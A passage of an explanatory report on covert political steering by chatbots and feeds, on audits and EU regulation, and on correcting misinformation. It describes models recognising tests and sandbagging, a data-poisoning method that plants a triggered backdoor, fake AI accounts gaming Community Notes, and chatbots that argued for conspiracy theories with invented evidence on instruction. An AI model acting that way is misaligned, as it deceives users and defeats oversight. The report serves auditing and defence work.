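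An inside assessor works with the company's permission, and a clean report is weaker evidence if the company chooses which systems the assessor may open and what the assessor may publish. Inside assessors and outside testers together would be a stronger check, because a company that hid an instruction from its assessor would still risk outside testers finding its effects.

### Political audits in 2026

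Several audits in 2026 looked at chatbots' political answers, and their headline figures are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested whether six chatbots gave correct, complete and current information about how to vote. It found problems in 29% of answers to ordinary voters' questions in English, and more than half of the problems were important omissions. An answer could pass this second test and fail Forum AI's because it leaned to one side or relied on a poor source.

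The evidence on which way chatbots lean is also mixed. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers in Forum AI's test, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides of a debate in a Washington Post analysis. The two results are compatible because Forum AI described the lean of only those answers it judged biased. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues found that all the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked for voting advice, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). In Japan, three of Miyazaki and Hall's five models most often recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party to voters who mentioned no policy.

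A chatbot's apparent politics can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only a sentence introducing the person asking. The table shows results for 500 opinion-poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

| Who the model was told was asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' |
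|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. A finding that a chatbot "leans left" therefore partly describes how it answers when an unnamed person gives it a questionnaire. The leftward shift for Democrats may be smaller because the models had less room to move left.

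Auditors can use these results to distinguish two kinds of slant, but only if they test with more than one kind of user. If a chatbot moves towards each user's politics, as ChatGPT did slightly in the Princeton audit, the most likely cause is a tendency to please people. If it pushes everyone towards the same policy, or argues against whatever each user believes, that tendency is a poor explanation and a hidden instruction becomes more plausible.

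*Polistemics* (2026), a proposal for a new test, notes that there is no standardised audit of political answers. A company can therefore dispute an unfavourable result by pointing to a different test, and will often have a reasonable case.

### Why a difference does not prove intent

The Japanese audit shows that a large difference in recommendations can misleadingly suggest deliberate promotion. Models from three rival companies all favoured the Communist Party, so a secret plan at one of them is a poor explanation. Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to what the models could read. The party's newspaper is on a fully open website, while major Japanese news organisations block the software that AI companies use to collect pages. The models also often mistook this newspaper for independent journalism.

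The same problem would arise with the budget chatbot. Its 580 conversations might show convincingly that it mentions basic income more than an older version did. The company could have added an instruction, but the new model might instead have learned from different text, or its search tool might have started returning articles about a pilot scheme. Someone might also have added a rule for an innocent purpose, such as telling users about government benefits.

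Auditors can rule out some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can switch off web search, use an account without memory, or ask the same underlying model without the company's instructions. If only the company's version brings up the policy, the cause is something the company added. To show that someone meant to steer users, investigators would still need the instruction, the messages of the people who wrote it, or an admission like the one xAI made about Grok. If the bias came from training, they might need access to the model itself.

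Intent matters for blame and for some legal penalties, but it matters less to voters, who get the same one-sided advice either way. If a company learns of a slant and leaves it in place, it can no longer claim the slant is accidental.

### Private memory and recognised tests

De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once, reached five of their six chatbots through APIs rather than the ordinary apps, and used no stored memories. They list these choices among the study's limits, and real users may get quite different answers.

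Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built an AI assistant from open components to measure how much stored memories about a user can affect which sources it cites. Six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms in 3,000 trials. Hagar kept the search results the same and changed only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media made the assistant 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories.

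Hagar could identify the cause because the assistant could be inspected, but nobody uses that assistant in daily life. The Princeton team studied the real ChatGPT and could not tell which memory had changed an answer. Researchers need both kinds of study, but neither would reliably catch an operator whose hidden instruction applied only to users with a certain job or worry in their stored profile. Test accounts with blank profiles would not trigger the instruction, however many questions researchers asked.

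An operator could also make a system behave well whenever it recognised a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions laboratories, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on the road. Language models seem able to recognise at least some audits. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was probably behind their questionnaire, 94% of the 353 answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

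Telling the models that an AI auditor was asking changed little, as the table shows. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the models were already responding as they would to a researcher, the extra sentence may have made no difference for that reason. The result also doesn't show how well a company could train a model to behave differently under test. The best protection is to make audits look like ordinary use, with questions copied from real conversations and accounts that have been active for months. The Princeton questions went through real accounts, but political scientists had written them. Donated data is closer still to ordinary use, provided the volunteers share conversations they had before anyone recruited them.

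### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the first draft, which covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability. Cohen argued that images that flash by too fast to see are a small part of the danger, and that machine learning is more worrying because it can find one person's weaknesses and adapt to them. Cohen also objected that the draft treated everyone outside the listed groups as if they had no weaknesses to exploit.

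The version that lawmakers adopted in 2024 is broader, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if all of the following are true:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
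- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Regulators may not have to prove what the operator wanted, because a distorting effect is enough, but companies can dispute what makes a technique "purposefully" manipulative.

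The ban requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover the budget chatbot. The remark about basic income changes most users' opinions slightly if at all, and few will make any decision because of it. A sponsored novel does little harm either. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if an adviser steered an anxious person towards a worthless weight-loss product with an expensive subscription.

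The test is poorly suited to political manipulation. Cohen writes that a manipulated voter loses authorship of the vote, and that widespread manipulation undermines the legitimacy of elections. But a hidden instruction that sways one voter in 100 might decide a close election without significantly harming any voter who could bring a complaint. The adopted text does count harm to groups, which might help, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

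### The Digital Services Act and its enforcement

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without anyone having to prove manipulation first. These services must assess the risks their systems pose to elections, users' well-being and fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is already public.

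ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026 and must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission classed it as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. It is less clear how far the rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web, as it might when helping with a budget. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. OpenAI will have to publish a register of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, which should make openly paid promotion easier to study than a hidden instruction.

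On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. A Japanese summary, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, gives three grounds. X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who bought them, its advertising register lacked information researchers needed, and it barred researchers from collecting public data. The last two directly affect outside audits, but the fine did not concern whether X's ranking system had steered anyone. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Musk is challenging the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on his side.

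The Commission has gone further into the design of recommendation systems with TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that features such as endless scrolling could put users into an "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Further preliminary findings followed in July and November. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer, and they do not oblige TikTok to change anything.

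### Paid auditors and ignored findings

The Act's yearly audits have a weakness, since the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the other work the auditor can do for the company, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that reason by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company.

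A more basic problem is that companies write their own risk assessments and can leave things out. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

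In December 2026 the Commission's investigation of Grok was still open. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot get results on child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, there is little reason to expect them to do better on disputed harms such as disinformation. Covert political influence would be even harder to address, because the company can blame the model's sources or the auditor's choice of questions.

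Public exposure has sometimes worked faster than regulation. xAI removed the instruction that protected Musk and Trump after users found it. But that instruction was short, easy to understand and embarrassing, unlike a slant of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The Princeton team also did not publish its finding until 9 November 2026, six days after the election.

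## Open systems and decentralised oversight

Auditors who can see only a chatbot's answers have to infer what produced them. If the company opened the system itself to inspection, they could look for the cause directly. A separate proposal is to divide ranking and checking among many independent parties, so that no single company decides what everybody sees. Either could exist without the other, since a monopoly could publish everything about its system and competing services could all keep theirs secret.

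A company can open four parts of a system, and each would expose a different kind of steering.

| What steers people | What would expose it | What could still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to promote a policy | The instructions in use | A bias from training |
| A rule that lifts one party's posts | The ranking code and its settings | A bias inside the model that the code relies on |
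| A bias the model learned | The model's weights, the numbers that training produced | Behaviour that only an unusual prompt sets off |
| Slanted or planted training examples | All the training data | Examples that look harmless one at a time |

### Grok's published instructions

Instructions are the easiest part to publish because they are ordinary text. Publishing them would be enough to expose the budget chatbot, since anyone who read them would find the order to argue about basic income. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the insertions about South Africa in May 2025 and promised regular updates. Few of its rivals did as much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a July comparison of AI companies, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed the instructions for its leading models.

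That same month, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI blamed instructions that included a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found no such line in the history of Grok's published instructions. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison advised it to automate the updates so that every change would appear. The line became public only because xAI quoted it in its explanation. An operator could deliberately leave out a line and never mention it. Outsiders can partly check for this by comparing the app's replies with those of the same model running on the published instructions.

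Publishing one part of an AI system reveals little about the other parts. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, but according to the Future of Life Institute, neither disclosed the instructions it used in its own chatbot service. Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 as one of two models in their eight-week field experiment. Studying its weights would not have revealed the hidden instruction, which the researchers had added separately.

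### What X released and what it held back

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. The first release, in 2023 when X was still called Twitter, showed how much each reaction counted. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

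Publishing code is a good way to expose favouritism that someone has written into it as a rule. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann states that earlier versions of the code directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts.

The public copy did not keep up with the real system. In March 2023 the company's chief executive said that the algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) counts only two substantive updates to the public copy after its first release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025.

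In January 2026 X published a rewritten system, in which a model similar to Grok predicts how each user will react to each post. This time X withheld the values it assigns to the different reactions "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that outsiders had the code but not the model needed to run it. John Thickstun of Cornell University thought the release was worse than unhelpful, because it gave people the false impression that they could use it for an audit. X added a small trained model in May, but the developer Björn Roberg still could not get the code to work. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, he counted more than sixty named settings whose values were missing.

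X restored the values on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release also included the filters that remove posts and a tool that shows people any labels limiting the reach of their posts. X said it wanted users to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

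The central formula is simple. X (2026) describes it as a weighted sum:

score = Σ (points for an action × predicted probability of that action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough that its writer produced with the help of AI, puts a like at 0.5 points, a reply at 5 and a report at −234. Suppose the model predicts that a certain user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving out the other actions, the score is

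0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.077.

Now suppose the model has learned to overestimate how often people reply to posts from one party, and predicts 2% instead of 1%. The score rises by 65%, to about 0.127, and the post moves up the feed. All the code and every value in the formula would still match what X published. The steering would come from the model's prediction, and it could happen without anyone at X intending it.

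Outsiders still lack the live model's weights, the prompts that X's systems use to classify posts, and several of the cut-off values for removing them, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release. They therefore can't replay a real user's feed and confirm that X ranked it as the code implies. In July, Musk had promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would be more useful than publishing more code. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some unnamed researchers saw the code before its release, but reading the code doesn't show whether the live system matches it.

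Regular releases usefully leave a history. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI's help, tracks the points for a predicted tap on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in late 2026. A company that kept publishing honestly could not gradually raise one side's posts by changing such a value without leaving a record. But Mick found that the last switch controlling a new penalty was not in the public code, so readers could not tell whether the penalty was in force.

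Researchers may learn more about a system's influence by experimenting on users than by reading its code. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the "For You" feed shifted their political opinions in a more conservative direction. The researchers did not need X's source code to find this effect, and could not have found it from the code alone.

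### Searching a model's weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own computers. They can ask it a million questions without the company knowing about the audit, and they can keep the version they tested and question it again after the company has replaced it. They can also look inside the model for patterns linked to a topic, or train it further and see what changes.

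Even this much access does not guarantee that they will find what someone has hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify those models. Asking questions failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. A little further training on correct answers did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing, which made them look as if they had.

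These results concern hidden abilities rather than hidden aims, so they do not apply directly to a chatbot that favours a policy. A hidden aim may be harder to find. Researchers who suspect a hidden ability know what a better answer would look like, but nobody knows how often an honest chatbot should mention basic income.

### Training data that looks harmless

Publishing the training data would let auditors look there for the source of a model's biases. They could search the data for planted examples and test any suspicious batch by training a model on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how both checks can fail.

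The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers. These contained only numbers, but such lists can carry statistical traces of the model that wrote them, which another copy of the same model can pick up in training. They then trained a fresh copy on these "poisoned" lists and asked it ordinary questions, but it never answered in German.

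Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. It had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Adding the clean lists had made the poison effective, since twenty times as much poison without them produced at most 4% German answers.

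Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of working out what goes with what. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly settles on the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect then stays invisible because ordinary questions contain no number task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so the name is the only explanation left. A simplified model puts the share of the behaviour that gets through at

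*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)]

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking German with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, *L* is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean ones, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The researchers chose the constants to show the pattern, so the closeness to the measured 72% proves little.

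The effect also appeared outside German. A few hundred outdated names for American birds, mixed with current ones, made a model talk like someone from the nineteenth century in 72% of its answers to Michael, compared with 8% without the current names. A model trained only on examples of cheating on tasks gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time when given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate under that instruction to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed about as low as in the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues also cite Keshavs, who planted a trigger-activated political bias in a language model.

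An auditor who receives only a sample of the training data therefore cannot clear it, and neither can one who tests each batch separately. The auditor would need all the data and enough computing power to train a model on the mixture. Even then, questions that did not mention Michael would not expose the backdoor. But the backdoor formed only when something distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German disappeared. Auditors could look for any feature that distinguishes one group of examples, then test the finished model on each feature they find. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such markers before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

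All these results come from small models. The researchers fine-tuned existing models instead of training them from scratch, and they designed the poisoned data themselves. We don't yet know whether anyone could plant a lasting political bias in a leading chatbot this way. But the experiments do show that publishing training data can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### Choosing who ranks the feed

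Bluesky, a social network similar to X, separates posts from the programs that rank them. Anyone can write a ranking program and run it on their own server. When a user opens a feed, the app gets a ranked list of post identifiers from that server, then fetches the posts and displays them in that order. A user who dislikes one ranking can switch to another without losing friends or followers.

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a recent example, MySky. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley designed it so that people can see how it ranks their posts and change the result. Anyone with a Bluesky account can use it.

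A choice of rankers helps against hidden influence in two ways. People can leave a ranker they distrust without leaving everyone they follow, which is hard to do on X. Outsiders can also run two rankers on the same posts and compare what each one ranks low. This makes it easier to spot omissions, which are the hardest kind of steering to notice in a single feed.

However, leaving may not end the influence. In the study of X users that Nature Asia summarises, the shift in opinions persisted after people returned to a chronological feed.

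### Agreement across opposed raters

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts, spreads out the checking instead. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked, so X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The core of the scoring works as follows:

1. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
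2. A program uses everyone's past ratings to place each rater and each note on a single scale. Nobody tells it about politics, but people who rate alike end up close together, and the scale often resembles left and right.
3. The program treats each rating as a sum: an overall baseline, plus the rater's general generosity, plus the note's general helpfulness, plus the rater's position multiplied by the note's position.
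4. It finds the values that fit all the ratings best, with a penalty that makes it prefer to explain approval by shared viewpoint before crediting the note itself.
5. X shows the note if its general helpfulness reaches a threshold, normally 0.40, and it passes some further checks.

Ignoring the penalty, suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's position is either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call note A helpful, and ten at −1 call it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.9. To fit both groups' ratings, 0.3 plus the note's helpfulness plus its position has to equal 1, and 0.3 plus its helpfulness minus its position has to equal 0. The note's position is therefore 0.5 and its helpfulness is only 0.2, so X does not show it.

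Note B gets an average of 0.8 from fifty raters in each camp. Its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so X shows it, even though its overall average is lower than note A's. If a thousand more supporters from the +1 camp approved note A, its helpfulness would still be 0.2.

Community notes reduce the spread of posts, but they arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) tracked about 40,000 posts. Once a note appeared, a post got roughly 46% fewer reposts than it would have without one, but over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%. If the 12% reduction comes entirely from the 46% cut in later reposts, those reposts would have made up about a quarter of the total without a note (0.12 ÷ 0.46), and the other three-quarters came before the note appeared.

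Coverage is poor too. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than nine in ten proposed notes never appear. One reason is that notes need agreement across camps, and many notes on bitterly disputed subjects never get it. Those are often the subjects a political manipulator would choose.

X publishes the scoring program and the ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the scoring and check the result, which they cannot do for the "For You" feed. But the method needs a public post that many people can see. Nobody can attach a note to a remark about basic income in a private chat unless the user shares it.

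### Reordering X without its permission

Piccardi and colleagues showed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) that outsiders can re-rank a feed even when the platform offers no choice of ranking. Their browser extension intercepted X's feed before it reached the screen. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved those posts up or down.

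The researchers tested changes to the order of one feed on 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of the hostile posts became about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became colder by about the same amount. The effect is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of ordinary change in the United States.

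Reordering feeds with a browser extension has a great advantage over published code as a form of oversight, because it measures what a ranking does to people and needs nothing from the company. But it reaches few people. An extension can't reorder the feed inside a phone app, and a company can break it by changing its website.

The experiment also shows why an independent ranker is not automatically safe. The same tool made some people warmer and others colder, and they would have found it hard to tell from the feed alone which version they had. Developers who used a ranker to calm politics without telling its users would also be manipulating them, even if the developers meant well.

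### What dispersal changes

Spreading power over many services can make it less likely that most people are manipulated at once, but it does not necessarily reduce the total amount of manipulation. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of secretly steering its users. With a single service, there is a 10% chance that everyone is steered. With ten services of equal size and independent operators, the chance that at least one steers its users is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The expected share of the public being steered is still 10%, but the chance that more than half the public is steered at once falls from 10% to about one in 7,000.

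Dispersal therefore makes it more likely that some manipulation occurs but far less likely that nearly everyone is manipulated, which counts against perfect manipulation. It also makes manipulation easier to expose, because people can compare a chatbot's answers with those of honest services. A user who learns that her chatbot is biased can switch to another. Under a monopoly, the public might not know what an unbiased answer looks like.

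Decentralisation also makes oversight harder, because each service needs its own audit. Journalists and researchers already struggle to monitor a handful of large companies, and a small service with a loyal following could steer its users for years without their noticing. The EU's rules for the largest platforms would not apply to it.

Open weights help manipulators as well as auditors. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and train it to favour a cause without any company seeing it. Shared training data carries a related risk, because anyone could upload a poisoned dataset that passes every test on its own but is activated when others mix in certain clean examples. Keeping all models closed would not be a clear improvement, because it would leave the strongest tools of persuasion with a few companies whose aims are hard to check.

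Publishing ranking rules can also help people game them. X gave security as its reason for withholding the values in January, and the worry is reasonable, because if a reply is worth ten times as much as a like, a propagandist knows to provoke replies. According to Mick, X has since added labels for posts that push people to reply, and posts with these labels lose the points for predicted replies. So X seems able to counter at least some gaming with new public rules, though it would have to keep revising them.

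AI accounts seriously threaten systems that rely on crowds. Note A in the example above failed because ten raters in the −1 camp rejected it. Its supporters could create fake accounts, have them rate dozens of old notes as members of that camp would, and then have them all approve note A. Fifteen such accounts would raise the camp's average from 0 to 0.6 and the note's helpfulness to 0.5, enough for X to show it. Seventeen fake accounts voting against note B in one camp could suppress it.

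X makes this harder by requiring contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. The real program also has other defences, and fake accounts that vote together leave traces. But the Zurich researchers kept up false identities on Reddit for months, and language models should be good at patiently imitating a political camp. The threat is greatest for notes with few raters. Since 2025 X has also let AI programs propose notes, which people still rate. This could speed up corrections or overload the raters.

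Most people will never use any of these choices, because they keep the settings they start with. X, for example, opens on the "For You" feed. If 5% of a network's users switched to an independent ranker, the other 95% would gain no direct protection, but they might still benefit indirectly. A few thousand people with a different feed are enough to reveal that the default one is burying something, even though they are far too few to change an election. Choice is therefore more useful for detecting manipulation than for protecting people from it, at least until somebody changes the default.

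The assumption that the services are independent may be the weakest part of the case. Ten chatbots with different names and owners could run on the same model, and a bias in that model would affect all ten. In the calculation above, the chance of everyone being steered at once would return to 10%, and comparing the services would not reveal the bias, because they would all agree. Even separate models can share a bias if they learned from the same sources, as the rival companies' models in the Japanese election audit probably did. Comparing services is therefore useful only to the extent that they were built differently, which few users can know.

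## Whether influence can be undone

Undoing influence can mean fixing a system, correcting a belief or reversing a decision, and success with one does not guarantee success with the others. Suppose a journalist exposes the budget chatbot a month after a referendum on basic income. The company can delete the hidden instruction in minutes. The woman with the household budget may or may not return to her old opinion when she hears the news, but she cannot change the vote she cast.

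### Corrections within minutes

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI can push people towards false beliefs and whether a second AI can reverse the change. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the third row of the table.

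| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, these models were on average about as good at spreading false beliefs as at removing them. People also rated GPT-4o more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

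The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have lied to them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o read the earlier conversation, including the first model's instructions, and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. In the fourth experiment, people whom the AI had talked out of a theory had the same kind of follow-up conversation, which did not undo the drop in their belief.

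These results are encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came minutes after the false claims, it reached everyone, and the correcting model had a full record of the first model's output. The researchers measured everything in one session, so the results do not show whether the correction lasted.

Preventing a false belief may be easier than correcting it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims in its case for a conspiracy theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by more than 60%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory as instructed, it shifted people's beliefs only 64% as far as it had without the accuracy rule.

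The accuracy rule did not remove the effect completely, because a model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. A correction that rebuts false claims would then have little to rebut. The rule would not stop the budget chatbot either, since everything it says about basic income could be true.

An operator who wants to mislead people would leave out such an instruction, so the safeguard has to come from the model's developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI mostly complied.

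### Corrections that arrive late

Psychologists have known for decades that a false claim can keep shaping people's judgement after they learn it is false. They call this the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a classic experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read an early report that blamed a warehouse fire on carelessness, then a later report that corrected this. People still relied on the first explanation, even when they remembered the correction.

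One explanation for why retracted claims keep influencing people is that people build a mental picture of what happened, and removing a cause leaves a gap in it. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested this idea with 435 people, who read that a waterworks had closed because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction of that accusation. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. When readers knew the sources beforehand, the accusation had less lasting influence if it came from a blogger. The accusation's source made no detectable difference when readers learned it only afterwards.

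Revealing the sponsor later may therefore do little to undo hidden influence. By the time a user learns who paid for her chatbot's advice, she has already used it to form her understanding of the subject. Rebutting the particular claims might help her more than naming the sponsor.

A fake video can influence people even when they are warned about it early. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. About half of those who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. In two of the three experiments, a comparison group watched a version with the confession drowned out by noise, and only 10–12% reached that conclusion from the video. The scenarios were fictional, so some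 participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story.

However, the influence that survives a correction is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of 0.05 on the correlation scale, where zero would mean complete removal. Corrections were less effective when the original source was credible, people had heard the claim repeatedly, or time had passed. All three are likely with an assistant that someone has trusted for months. Corrections were more effective when they came from the source of the false claim, so the chatbot that misled people may be the best one to correct them, but its operator may be reluctant to arrange this.

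The effect of a detailed correction can also last. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and then explaining what was false. False beliefs and false memories had declined, and the stories' small effects on planned health behaviour had disappeared. The researchers were unwilling to leave anyone misinformed during the pandemic, so they had no uncorrected group for comparison, and ordinary forgetting may explain some of the improvement.

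The effect of a correction can also fade. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who asked people to rate the same statements before a correction, just after it and a month later. Belief in the false statements moved back towards its original level when people did not remember the correction, but never rose above it.

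### How long AI persuasion lasts

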